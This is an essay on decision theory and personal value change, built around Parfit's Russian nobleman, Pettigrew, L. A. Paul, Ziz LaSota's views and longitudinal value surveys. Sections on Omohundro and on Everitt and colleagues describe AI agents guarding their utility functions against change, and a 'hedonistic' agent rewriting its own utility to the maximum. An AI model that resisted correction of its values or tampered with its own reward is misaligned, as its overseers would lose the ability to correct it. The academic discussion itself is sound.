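Derek Parfit, who also devised the hitchhiker case, describes a Russian nobleman who has years to prepare and a good idea of what he will come to want. The subject who drinks a soda, by contrast, can't tell which craving she will get.

The case appears in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks her as "his corrupted later self". In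 middle age, he changes his mind and asks for her consent.

Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly regard herself as still bound. On his view, what matters in a person's survival is the psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, that carry over from one time to another. You have many of these links to yourself next month and far fewer to yourself in forty years. He uses "later self" for what comes after a marked weakening of the links.

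### How Ulysses differs

Ulysses also arranged for others to ignore his future requests, but his crew had an easier decision. Parfit compares him to a smoker who makes you promise never to give him cigarettes. You can refuse the smoker when he begs because addiction clouds his judgment, as the Sirens' song clouds Ulysses's. But most of us think a person whose judgment is unclouded can always release us from a promise we made to him. A general may order his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, but if he then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

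The Russian is calm and sane when he asks for his land back. His wife can refuse him only if she thinks the man she made her promise to in some sense no longer exists.

The two changes also differ in how long they last. Before he hears the song, and again once it is out of earshot, Ulysses wants to get home, so he would endorse the ropes for nearly all of his life. The Russian may be a socialist for ten years and a contented landlord for thirty. If he should act on the values he holds longest, he should keep the estate.

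Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the young man's talk of selves undermines his own plan. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, he can't sign away land that a later self will inherit. His wife has aged twenty years too, so her links to the woman who promised have weakened, and she may no longer be bound. Beck adds that marriage vows lapse when a spouse dies. If the loss of his ideals counts as a death, she is his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

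The point about the widow is partly a joke, but the first objection is serious. If the two selves are like two people, the younger one is giving away somebody else's estate, and if they are one person, he can change his mind. Parfit himself discusses a boy who starts to smoke and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later, and writes that "future selves have no vote" and need protection. The young Russian has a better cause than the boy, but he cares about as little for what his older self will want.

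### The theories need a utility function first

Signing the document causally raises the chance that the peasants will get the land, so an agent with the young man's utilities signs whether it follows CDT, EDT, TDT, UDT or FDT. The document works like the lock in the penny game. The young man is a sophisticated chooser, because he can't rely on his older self to be resolute about a plan he no longer likes.

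None of these theories determines whether the young man's utilities or the older man's should count, because each takes a utility function as given.

UDT is only an apparent exception. A UDT agent never abandons his starting point, so if the Russian followed UDT with the utilities he had at twenty, he would give the land away at fifty without a document or a promise. But he would then still be acting on his old utilities, unlike the man in the story. If he adopted UDT at fifty, with a landlord's utilities, he would keep the estate.

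### Why an agent usually guards its values

The young man protects his ideals for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. *Preference stability*, an essay on LessWrong, explains the argument. Gandhi foresees that if he took the pill, he would want to murder people and would do it. He thinks this is bad, and his later approval wouldn't make it better. An agent that cared only about making paperclips would refuse to stop caring about them, because then there would be fewer paperclips.

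The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that almost any sufficiently capable AI system would protect its utility function in this way. If a malicious suggestion gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would then work against everything it now wants.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove when this argument works. They compare three kinds of agent in a model where each can replace its own utility function at every step.

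| Agent | Judges the future by | Allows for how its changed self will act? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The values it will have then | Makes no difference | Rewrites its values so that everything satisfies them |
| Ignorant | Its present values | No | Is indifferent, and may change itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present values | Yes | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present values |

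Each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. A hedonistic agent that makes everything worth 1 therefore scores 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and no agent can score higher. In one example, an agent built to win at chess finds a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that it would then stop trying to win.

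The young Russian is a realistic agent. A hedonistic agent would look forward to losing his ideals because he would be happy as a landlord, and an agent ignorant of the coming change in his values would see no need for a document.

But the theorem covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. The Russian never chooses to stop being a socialist, and people can't inspect and lock their own values as a program might. He can have every reason to resist the change and still have a landlord's values at fifty. So the argument about Gandhi's pill doesn't support the claim that real people's values stay fixed.

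### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Some philosophers argue that an agent need not protect its goals even when it can. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, point out that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal on Monday and does nothing to pursue it on Tuesday has not neglected any goal it had that day.

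A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic says she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

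Another commenter writes the two ways of judging the future as formulas. If V₀ is what the agent values now, Vₜ is what it will value at time t, and sₜ is the state of the world at time t, the agent can maximize the expected value of either

Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ).

The first agent protects its goals. The commenter notes that the second would like to switch immediately to very easy goals, as the hedonistic agents do.

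Southan answers that an agent could judge by its present goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it happens after the agent has lost that goal. That describes some wants well. Someone who likes cake doesn't usually want to be made to eat it after she stops liking it. But the young Russian wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he still cares about them. The critic is right about wants like his, though Southan and colleagues are right that rationality about means doesn't tell him to have such wants.

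### When an agent would accept new values

By its own present standards, an agent should accept a change in its values if

E[U now, if I change] > E[U now, if I don't].

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on the same condition. In his design, a program that can rewrite itself may replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one.

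A change of goals sometimes passes this test. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that makes itself want revenge, even when revenge harms it, and lets its enemies know. If the threat deters them, its original goals are safer. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a very poor system might accept payment for taking on a marketer's goals, and one that had lost a war would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed.

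Two agents may also gain by exchanging values. In a LessWrong discussion started by erratio, the commenter Mestroyer imagines Alex, who paints well but cares only about how much good music people compose, and Beth, who composes well but cares only about paintings. If they swap values, Alex will paint and Beth will compose. Each then gets more of what they originally wanted, provided both go through with the swap.

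A series of small changes to an agent's values can add up to a change the agent would have refused. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to become 1% more willing to murder. He could do so much good with the money that refusing seems odd. But suppose that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming at most 5 percentage points more murderous. The original accepts a drop to 95% of his pacifism, the 95% Gandhi accepts a drop to 90%, and after twenty such steps he has no pacifism left. The essay suggests that he pick a line in advance, such as 95%, and commit to stopping there. If Gandhi followed TDT, he might treat his first step as settling all the later ones and refuse it, because each later Gandhi would reason as he does. He would have to assume, though, that a Gandhi who minds murder half as much still runs the same computation.

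People can also want to have other values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all, yet wishes he cared about frivolity a little. He will come to care about it if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Omohundro treats a utility function that refers to itself as an obscure exception to his argument. Giang's wish doesn't seem obscure, and an agent with a similar wish may welcome the kind of change that Gandhi refuses.

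### A deal across thirty years

The young Russian fights his later self, but two selves with different values could instead help each other. An example invented for this report shows how.

At twenty-five, a man can save money for his retirement. This costs the young self 1 and gives the old self 3. At fifty-five, he can honor a gift of land that he planned in his youth. This costs the old self 1 and gives the young self 3. There is no document and no promise, so the old self is free to keep the land. The young self will never feel his 3. He gets it because he wants the peasants to have the land, and they will. (If he cared only about his own experiences while young, nothing the old self did could benefit him.)

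| | Old self honors the gift | Old self keeps the land |
|---|---|---|
| Young self saves | Young 2, old 2 | Young −1, old 3 |
| Young self spends | Young 3, old −1 | Both 0 |

Under CDT, the young self doesn't save and the old self doesn't honor the gift. At fifty-five, the old self can't change whether the young self saved, and he would lose 1 by honoring the gift either way. The young self foresees this and expects to lose 1 by saving and get nothing in return, so both end up with 0.

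If the two selves' choices are linked, so that either both do their part or neither does, each compares gaining 2 with gaining 0. Both therefore act, and each gains 2.

Unlike the copies in a prisoner's dilemma, the young and old selves act one after the other, which makes the deal easier. Suppose the old self's policy is to honor the gift only if he finds the savings. Then saving causes the gift, and even a CDT agent will save at twenty-five if he gives that policy a probability q of more than one-third, so that 3q > 1.

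The old self is the one who needs a different theory. Like Parfit's traveler once she is home, he already has the benefit and is free to give nothing in return. Under FDT, he reasons that if his decision function had returned "keep the land", the young self would have foreseen it and spent the money. This reasoning works only if the young self's forecast depends on that function. If the young self relied on a statistic about how many socialists turn conservative, FDT treats any match between the forecast and the decision as a coincidence, as in MacAskill's example of the Scots, and the old self keeps the land.

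### Does the link survive different values?

Under Yudkowsky's strict definition, two selves with different utility functions run different computations. We can't ignore this difference the way we could ignore the color of Andy's walls, because the decision is about the land and the two selves disagree about what should happen to it.

The disagreement between the two selves disappears if their choices are described more abstractly. Each self can give up 1 so that someone with different values, who faces the same choice, gains 3. If both selves use the same decision procedure and describe the choice to it this way, it may return the same answer both times, even though "yes" means saving at twenty-five and giving up land at fifty-five. TDT has no rule for deciding whether that counts as one computation.

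A self who is unsure whether the two choices are linked can make the same calculation as a TDT agent who meets a stranger in a prisoner's dilemma. If the probability of a link is s, doing his part gains him 2 with probability s and otherwise loses him 1, so he should do it if 2s > 1 − s, or s > 1/3.

That threshold is low, but s could easily fall below it by middle age. The old self may make decisions differently as well as want different things. He may also describe the problem differently, seeing the gift as a young man's folly rather than as his half of a bargain.

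The deal doesn't help Parfit's Russian. The estates come from his family, so his younger self has made no sacrifice that the landlord he becomes would have to repay.

### Selfish values and the word "me"

In the invented example, the young self's wish is about peasants, while the old self's is about his own comfort. Wei Dai argues that selfish wishes like the old self's are hard to reconcile with UDT. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to design an agent that cares more about itself than about others.

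- Its utility can depend on what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, an idealized agent from the theory of machine learning.
- Its utility can depend on the state of the world and never change, as in UDT, but include a detailed description of the agent from the moment of its creation.
- Its utility can depend on the world and change as the agent learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

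The first and third agents refuse to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging. The third, for example, stops caring about anyone who saw heads once it sees tails. Neither is reflectively consistent, because before the toss both would have wanted to be agents who pay. The second is consistent, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

A commenter gives a simpler case. You are about to be copied, and one of the two copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. If you care only about your own pleasure and are equally likely to turn out to be either copy, you expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units from the first option and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit from the second. So you want the chooser to pick the second option. But the chooser will also care only about its own pleasure, so it will pick the first. An egoist therefore has a reason to change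 his values before he is copied.

Another commenter objects that an agent needs no description of itself, because its values can point to whoever is doing the valuing. He compares this to an address in a computer's memory, which refers to whatever is stored there and would refer to something else on another machine. This explains how a newborn could be selfish, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency. After the copying there are two pointers, and each refers to a different person. Something similar happens as a man ages if his "me" means the man he is now, because the word refers to one stage of his life when he is twenty and another when he is fifty.

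Dai thinks an AI that discovers its values are of the third kind would freeze them as they stand, because that is best by its current values. A person who makes the same discovery might instead decide that letting observations change his values was a mistake, and rewind them. If he rewinds to before his first observation, he is no longer selfish. Dai doesn't know which is right, or whether people should keep their "irrational" way of deciding. The young Russian wants to freeze his values at twenty, and his wife might urge him at fifty to rewind to that point, but neither has shown why twenty is the right age to stop.

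### Taking an average

Pettigrew would let all of a person's selves count. He first asks which values should guide a decision: those the person has now, those he will have when he feels the effects, those he holds longest, or some mixture. His answer is a weighted average,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where each Uᵢ is the utility function of one past, present or future self and the weights add up to 1. The person then maximizes expected utility in the usual way.

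In the invented example, this produces cooperation without any link. Suppose each self weights its own values at 60% and the other's at 40%. Saving is then worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the young self, and honoring the gift is worth the same to the old one. Both cooperate as long as neither weights its own values above 75%.

An average, though, requires comparing the two selves' utilities, which the deal did not. If we write the old self's numbers in units a tenth the size, honoring the gift lowers his utility by 10 and saving raises it by 30. He wants the same things as before, and both selves still benefit from the deal. But with a weight of 60% on the old self and 40% on the other, honoring the gift now comes out at 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.8, and he keeps the land. Pettigrew spends a chapter on how to put different selves on one scale. One rule he considers sets each self's worst outcome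 at 0 and its best at 1, but that would give a fanatic and a man who hardly minds either way the same range.

Averaging also doesn't resolve the Russian's conflict with himself if the weights change as he does. Suppose giving the land away is worth 3 to the young man and −3 to the landlord, and each gives his own values a weight of 60%. The young man values the gift at 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 and signs, while the landlord values it at −0.6 and asks his wife to revoke it. They would agree on the gift's value only if they used the same weights. Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about a self to whom you have fewer links, which is a reason their weights might differ. Pettigrew accepts that changing weights can leave a person open to exploitation, but denies that this makes the person irrational.

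He also considers a principle under which someone who has benefited from another person's sacrifice should give that person's values some weight. Applied within one life, it would require the old self in the invented example to honor the gift, because he has the savings. It would not apply to the Russian landlord, because there was no deal.

### Values you can't yet judge

To take an average, you must know roughly what your later utilities will be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that you can't know this for some of the largest choices. Having a child, for example, may teach you something you couldn't have learned any other way and change what you care about most. In that case, you can't assign a utility to being a parent beforehand. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether you want to discover what that life is like and who you will become.

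A natural reply is to treat your future utilities like any other uncertainty and estimate them from what other parents report. Paul answers that it is inauthentic to settle such a personal choice by statistics about strangers. Pettigrew, who wrote his book while trying to decide whether to adopt a child, devotes a chapter to this exchange.

Paul's objection has less force in the Russian's case because his aim is to give the peasants the land, not to choose the life that will feel best. At twenty, he can want this even if he has no idea how it feels to be a landlord and knows nothing about his own middle age.

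In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire a value. For example, someone takes a class in classical music because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. She knows that her present liking for music doesn't fully justify the effort. She acts partly on a reason that she expects to grasp properly only once she has changed. Giang may be an aspirant of this kind.

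This is a problem for the argument about Gandhi's pill. Everitt and colleagues note that if an agent's utility function is supposed to improve as it learns, a realistic agent will want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. The music student should perhaps drop the class if she judges only by what she likes now. If it is reasonable for her to stay, then rationality can't consist only of judging every change by present values, unless we count her wish to care more about music among those values.

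Callard's account helps explain why losing one's ideals seems worse than acquiring a taste for music, since the young Russian isn't trying to become a landlord and doesn't admire the man he expects to be. But it doesn't show that the young man is right. The landlord could say that he grew up, and that his younger self couldn't have recognized the change as growing up.

### Do the deeper values stay the same?

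If the Russian's deeper values never changed, there would be no conflict to settle. Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* that fundamental preferences do sometimes change, but they take seriously the possibility that whenever people seem to want something new, they have only learned more about how to get what they always wanted.

One way to defend the idea that values stay constant is to include a person's age in the description of the outcome. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a terrifying theme park when he is ninety. He loves such rides today but probably won't at ninety. A single utility function can cover both ages if it rates "a wild ride at thirty" high and "a wild ride at ninety" low. Erik can accept that rating today, so he keeps his £50 and doesn't want to force the trip on his older self.

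The same move fails for the Russian. If one constant function rated giving the land away high at twenty and keeping it high at fifty, he would accept that rating at twenty and be content to let his older self keep the estate. Instead he signs a document to prevent it. The same goes for Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, who wants to bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity because he expects to prefer his children when he retires. If you want to bind yourself against a change you foresee, and you don't expect to be confused or tempted, that is a good sign that the change isn't already part of what you want.

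Learning could still explain some of the change. If the landlord has found out that the gift would ruin the peasants, the young man would presumably want him to revoke it. A better document would have let his wife consent to revoking the gift if she judged that the facts had changed, but not if only his wishes had. Some of the rest may be new preferences about questions on which he previously had no view. At twenty, the Russian may not have had a view about what he owed his children because he had no children.

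The young man would give up his family's wealth so that the peasants could have land, and the landlord he becomes won't. A defender of constant values can always say that at a deeper level both men want to do what is right, and differ only over what that is. That may be true, but if his willingness to give up the wealth can change while his deeper values stay the same, then the values he held at twenty didn't determine what he would choose at fifty.

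## A person's choices as made long ago: the argument and the evidence

Ziz LaSota, an American blogger, presents the strongest form of the picture in "Choices Made Long Ago", an essay on her blog Sinceriously. On her view, the landlord who wanted his estates back at fifty already had the same values at twenty, but nobody had yet made him an offer that would reveal them.

The argument is that every choice a person can face is between different amounts of things she values. What she chooses depends on the rates at which she trades those things off, so we can treat all her choices as made once, outside time. Core values hardly change, so her rates today are roughly the ones she has always had. If this is right, deciding is mostly a way for her to find out what she already prefers.

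Her other ideas fit this view. In *The Zizians*, a hostile guide published under a pseudonym, Mojave reports that she divides a person into "structure", which covers identity and skills, and "core", which picks the person's strategy and can't be changed by anyone. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, Danielson, writing as a former friend who started a housing project with her, recalls her interest in the idea that power reveals and magnifies what a person already is.

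In *Net Negative*, her memoir of a 2016 workshop, LaSota recalls not really believing that TDT applied between humans, but she wondered whether it bound her in one case. She had asked colleagues to judge whether her work would do more harm than good, and they might not judge honestly if they foresaw that she would react very badly to an unfavorable verdict. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, she would do better to be someone whose later behavior gave them no reason to worry. She also describes her earlier decision to try to save the world rather than destroy it as almost certainly deterministic, although it had felt uncertain to her. As in Gardner's prime number example, she could be unsure of the output even if it was already fixed.

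LaSota is now better known for the people around her, whom the press calls the Zizians, a name they don't use. In June 2026, Ramer reported for the Associated Press, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, that a Pennsylvania prosecutor had charged one member over the 2022 killing of her parents, and that the authorities didn't think she had acted alone. A defendant in Vermont has pleaded not guilty over the death of a Border Patrol agent in January 2025, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. In California, one person is charged with murdering a landlord that same month, and a trial over an earlier attack on him is due to start in January 2027. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive, and in March 2026 a judge granted her lawyer's request to have her competency to stand trial evaluated. Neither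 Mojave's account of the group nor Danielson's shows that a decision theory led anyone to kill. Mojave says the group used FDT to justify never surrendering. Danielson, who broke with LaSota in March 2022, denies that the group was a cult before then and thinks the killings contradict LaSota's beliefs.

### An hour for $30

Suppose a woman values an hour of her free time at $30. She will give up t hours for m dollars if m is more than 30t, and she will pay m dollars to save t hours if m is less than 30t.

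| Offer | Dollars per hour | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| $45 for an hour's tutoring | 45 | Takes the work |
| A $10 voucher for half an hour in a queue | 20 | Walks past |
| A taxi that costs $12 more than the bus and saves 20 minutes | 36 | Takes the bus |
| A direct flight that costs $50 more and saves two hours | 25 | Buys the ticket |

She may have heard of the flight only today and may spend ten minutes thinking it over. But anyone who knew her rate could have worked out her answer years ago, along with her answers to offers that nobody will ever make.

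A real person's price for an hour's work may vary over the day. Because she gets tired, she asks $30 for each of the first eight hours she works in a day, $45 for the ninth and $60 for the tenth. She therefore accepts $50 for an hour's work in the morning but refuses it for the tenth hour. Her values are the same at both times, but they determine a schedule of prices rather than a single price. Tiredness can also spoil her judgment. If she irritably turns down $500 at midnight and regrets it at breakfast, the fault lies in her decision procedure, and her schedule of prices doesn't explain the refusal.

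Her price also depends on how much money she has. Economists often model this by taking the utility of a sum of money to be its natural logarithm. If she has $30,000, and an hour of freedom is worth 0.001 on that scale, her lowest price for the hour is

$30,000 × (e^0.001 − 1) ≈ $30.

If an inheritance brings her up to $300,000, the same formula gives about $300. Her utility function hasn't changed, though a friend who noticed only the tenfold rise in her price might think the money had changed her.

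The picture can account for both complications. She has a utility function that gives a rate for every level of tiredness and wealth, rather than a single rate, and she may have had that function for a long time.

The picture fits less well when she can't put a price on an hour. Suppose it is her last evening with her brother before he moves abroad. She would refuse $50 to work that evening and accept $20,000, but between $300 and $3,000 she has no preference. She doesn't consider the two options exactly equal, because if they were equal at $1,000, another $50 would decide the matter, and it doesn't. So for offers in this range there is no earlier answer to find. On one philosophical view, she can give herself a new reason by committing to one option. If she stays with her brother and from then on treats such evenings as not for sale, that value comes from her choice.

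Finally, her rate may simply change. At forty she has the same savings, in real terms, and works the same hours as at twenty-five, but she now wants $50 for an hour she used to sell for $30. She therefore refuses an offer of $40 that she would have accepted at twenty-five. As with the Russian nobleman, adding her age to the description of the outcome restores a constant function only if, at twenty-five, she would have been content for her older self to refuse the $40.

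### From a fixed rule to fixed choices

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every option offers amounts of things the person values.
2. Her utility function, together with her beliefs, ranks the options.
3. Her decision procedure returns the option at the top of the ranking.
4. So whenever she has the same utility function, beliefs, options and procedure, she makes the same choice.
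5. Her utility function and her procedure stay the same throughout her life.
6. So what she has valued since long ago settles how she would answer any offer, given what she believes when it comes.

The meaning of "things she values" in the opening premise is unclear. If the phrase covers anything that could sway her, the premise rules out no choice. If it means a list of goods such as money, leisure and company, someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend when it benefits nobody is a counterexample.

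The claim about ranking holds only if her preferences fit together as a utility function requires. Someone with Allais preferences doesn't meet that condition, and neither does the woman who can't put a price on the evening with her brother. The claim about her procedure holds only if she does what she ranks highest. A worker who always means to save and never does may not meet this second condition.

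If we grant all this, she makes the same choice whenever the inputs are the same. Yudkowsky's diagrams can show her what else depends on that choice, but they give her no reason to expect to be running the same computation in fifteen years.

The argument therefore depends on the premise that her utility function and procedure stay the same, which no decision theory in this family establishes. If her rule is to accept any offer that beats her rate, then it is timelessly true, as a sum is, that the rule accepts $40 when her rate is $30 and rejects it when her rate is $50.

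The word "timeless" makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. Perhaps there is a single, dateless fact about everything a person will ever choose. That fact could still include her answering yes to a question at twenty-five and no to the same question at forty. Saying that she made these choices *long ago* gives them a date, and it is true only if she already had the values behind them at that time. A six-year-old has no view on how much pay would make up for an hour of lost free time. If she has one by twenty-five, she acquired it through something that her values at six may not have determined.

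The argument might still be roughly right for an adult whose values drift slowly. Suppose the woman gets offers spread evenly between $0 and $100 an hour. If her own rate moves from $30 to $33, she changes 3% of her answers, and if it moves to $50, she changes 20%. Someone who knew her at twenty-five could predict most of what she would do at forty. But the approximation is least accurate for the choices she would think of as decisions. She hardly needs to think about an offer of $2 an hour, or one of $95. If only the offers between $20 and $60 make her deliberate, a move from $30 to $50 reverses half of those answers.

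Mojave describes another mistake, confusing a fixed policy with doing the same thing every time. On this account, LaSota's followers reason that giving in to a demand means choosing to be someone others can coerce, so they should never surrender. Refusing can be the better policy, as it was in counterfactual blackmail, but only if the other side usually leaves people alone when it expects them to refuse. Police who answer an emergency call will come whatever they expect the people there to do, so a policy of fighting them doesn't keep them away.

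Mojave similarly objects that the group ignores differences in power. Mojave suspects that this reasoning played a part in 2019, when LaSota and others reportedly screamed at the police who surrounded them at a protest, but admits to speculating about their motives. Danielson, who took part, calls the protest peaceful and says someone had falsely reported a gun. Whatever happened that day, a person can keep one lifelong policy of defying a blackmailer who is reading her intentions and cooperating with the police.

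### New beliefs and deeper values

A defender of fixed values can accept that people's answers change and still hold that their values don't. Many of the changes come from learning. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation between the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson points out that choosing to have many clothes is a strategy, not a value. Someone who moves to a smaller room and gives away half her wardrobe may have changed only her strategy.

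A change in how someone describes their values can also look like a change in the values themselves. Mojave quotes a passage in which LaSota says that she used to describe herself as a villain and now calls her values good. She says that her values stayed the same, but that she stopped letting people who thought it acceptable to eat meat define "good".

The defender can go further and say that whenever a value changes, a deeper one explains why. Callard offers some support for this when she says that a person may settle a conflict between values by appealing to a higher value, which she isn't then questioning. So every revision leaves at least one value in place, but no single value has to last through all of them. A woman might give up chasing money at thirty because she wants to be useful, and give up being useful at fifty because she wants peace.

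A commenter in *Whence unchangeable values*, a forum discussion, mentions a theory that does name lasting values. In this theory, one part of the mind, the "master", has long-term values such as health, sex, power and the approval of a circle of people. It sets the shorter-term aims of another part, the "slave", which values them for their own sake. When those aims change, the master may only have found a better way to satisfy the same long-term values.

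This could well be true of some people, but it gives little support to the idea that their choices were made long ago. The commenter adds that what wins approval can change when a person's social circle changes. Suppose the woman who sells her time has always wanted approval above everything. In her twenties she works among people who admire long hours, and she charges $30 an hour. In her thirties she joins a circle that admires a full life outside work, and she raises her price to $50. Her deepest value is the same, but her answer to a $40 offer now depends on whom she happened to meet. A value as general as wanting approval may last a lifetime and leave most of her choices open, while one as specific as a fixed hourly price settles her choices but may well change.

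The division between core and structure has the same weakness. In *Net Negative*, a colleague asks LaSota about putting off the verdict on her work for a year or more. She answers that by then she would very probably no longer be a person who trusted other people's judgment in that way. She expected to respond very differently to the same verdict. A believer in unchangeable cores can attribute her loss of trust to structure, but then her core didn't determine whether she would accept the verdict.

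### What could show that a value had changed?

The claim that a person's values are fixed risks being impossible to refute. However erratic she is, some unchanging function pairs every offer she receives in her life, and its date, with the answer she gives. If her "true" values are whatever fits the complete list of her choices, they are certain to be constant, but we could never have used them to predict any of those choices.

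To make the claim testable, its defender has to say in advance which values are supposed to last and what they imply. We could ask the woman at twenty-five what she would charge for an hour at different levels of wealth and tiredness, and what she would charge if she learned, for example, that long hours damage the heart. Suppose she says this news would raise her price from $30 to $35. At forty she has learned exactly that, nothing else relevant has changed, and she asks $50. The news explains $5 of the $20 increase, and the other $15 looks like a change in what she wants.

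A defender could reply that she misjudged at twenty-five how the news would affect her. That is possible, and people may often be bad at such forecasts. But a defender who gives this reply whenever a prediction fails is again inferring her values from the finished list of her choices.

Nobody has run a test like this on the people in LaSota's story, though Danielson gives an unusually full account of one change of mind. In March 2022 Danielson mostly shared LaSota's bleak view of human nature, which was bleakest about people who weren't vegans. Danielson then moved across the country and came to reject much of that view, because it couldn't explain the repeated kindness of people there who ate meat. Most of this change is learning. Danielson still has childhood aims, such as ending death, but also reports a much greater interest in psychological healing, "as means and ends". If healing has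 become an end, Danielson now wants something for its own sake that mattered less before. A believer in fixed cores could say that healing mattered all along and that trauma had hidden this. Danielson's testimony can't rule that out, because nobody recorded in enough detail what Danielson wanted beforehand.

Danielson also says that LaSota was much kinder before the 2019 protest, and blames what followed on a series of shocks. Someone who believes that power reveals what a person already is might say the same of hardship, and conclude that the later LaSota was the real one. The change in her behavior is consistent with both explanations.

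The same account attributes to LaSota's circle the idea that any moral flaw is a sign that a person will end up wholly committed to betraying others. This idea uses the picture of choices made long ago to judge people, treating one bad act as representative of all their other choices. Even if values never changed, we would learn very little from one act. If the woman refuses $25 for an hour, we learn only that her price is higher than that. Suppose it lies between $0 and $100. By offering the midpoint of the remaining range each time, we could find it to within a dollar in seven questions. If she cared about ten things and traded them all at constant rates, we would need to find nine rates, which would take about 63 honest answers, and a single lapse gives us only one.

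### Surveys of the same people over time

Psychologists have asked the same people about their values repeatedly over periods of years. Many use questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include power, achievement, tradition, security and benevolence. In one version, people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so that neighbors, such as tradition and conformity, tend to go together, while opposites, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, tend to conflict. Researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each answer to show which values she ranks highest, regardless of whether she tends to give high or low ratings overall.

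"Stable" can mean several things in these studies. Suppose three people rate the importance of security at twenty-five and again at forty-five.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average | Order among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At twenty-five | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| At forty-five, if everyone changes alike | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| At forty-five, if Ana and Cleo trade places | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Cleo, Ben, Ana |

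The fixed-values claim is about each person separately, so a stable order or a stable average isn't enough to support it. The order stays the same if everyone comes to care far more about security by the same amount. If Ana and Cleo trade places, two of the three people have changed a good deal, but the average is the same.

Researchers usually report stability of order as a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same relative position and 0 if the early ratings don't help to predict the later ones. A high correlation leaves more room for change than it seems to. If the average and the spread of the ratings stay the same, a correlation of r means that individual changes have a standard deviation of

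√(2(1 − r))

times the spread between people. For a correlation of 0.7, that comes to about 0.77, so individual changes are typically about three-quarters as large as the differences between one person and another. Some of this is noise, because people don't answer a questionnaire in exactly the same way even a week later.

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. People's positions relative to one another on each value stayed largely the same, while average ratings shifted a little, in ways that depended on age. Three years is a short time to look for a change like the Russian's. Vecchione and colleagues, in *Stability and Change of Basic Personal Values in Early Adulthood* (2016), followed a smaller group of young Italians for eight years, through most of their twenties. Their relative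 positions also stayed fairly stable, while some average priorities moved and individuals changed in different ways.

The changes seem to be more than noise. In *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (2009), Bardi and colleagues combined four studies that surveyed the same people more than once. When someone's rating of one value went up, their ratings of compatible values tended to rise slightly and their ratings of conflicting values tended to fall. Careless answers wouldn't follow Schwartz's circle in this way. A passing mood might produce the pattern, if someone who feels anxious that week rates both security and tradition higher. But people who had been through more life-changing events also changed more, which is harder to explain by mood.

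A later project led by Bardi, *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), comes closest to testing whether circumstances reveal people's values or form them. Her team studied new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new lives early on. This favors LaSota's side, since it suggests that people with certain values choose to join the police, rather than acquiring those values there. But people's values then changed more when the transition had altered more of their lives, most clearly among the migrants.

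Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, also groups emigration with parenthood as a decision that may change a person's values. The surveys don't show how much of the migrants' change was learning. Someone who rates security higher after a year abroad may have come to care more about being safe, or may have learned how quickly a foreigner can lose a job and a home.

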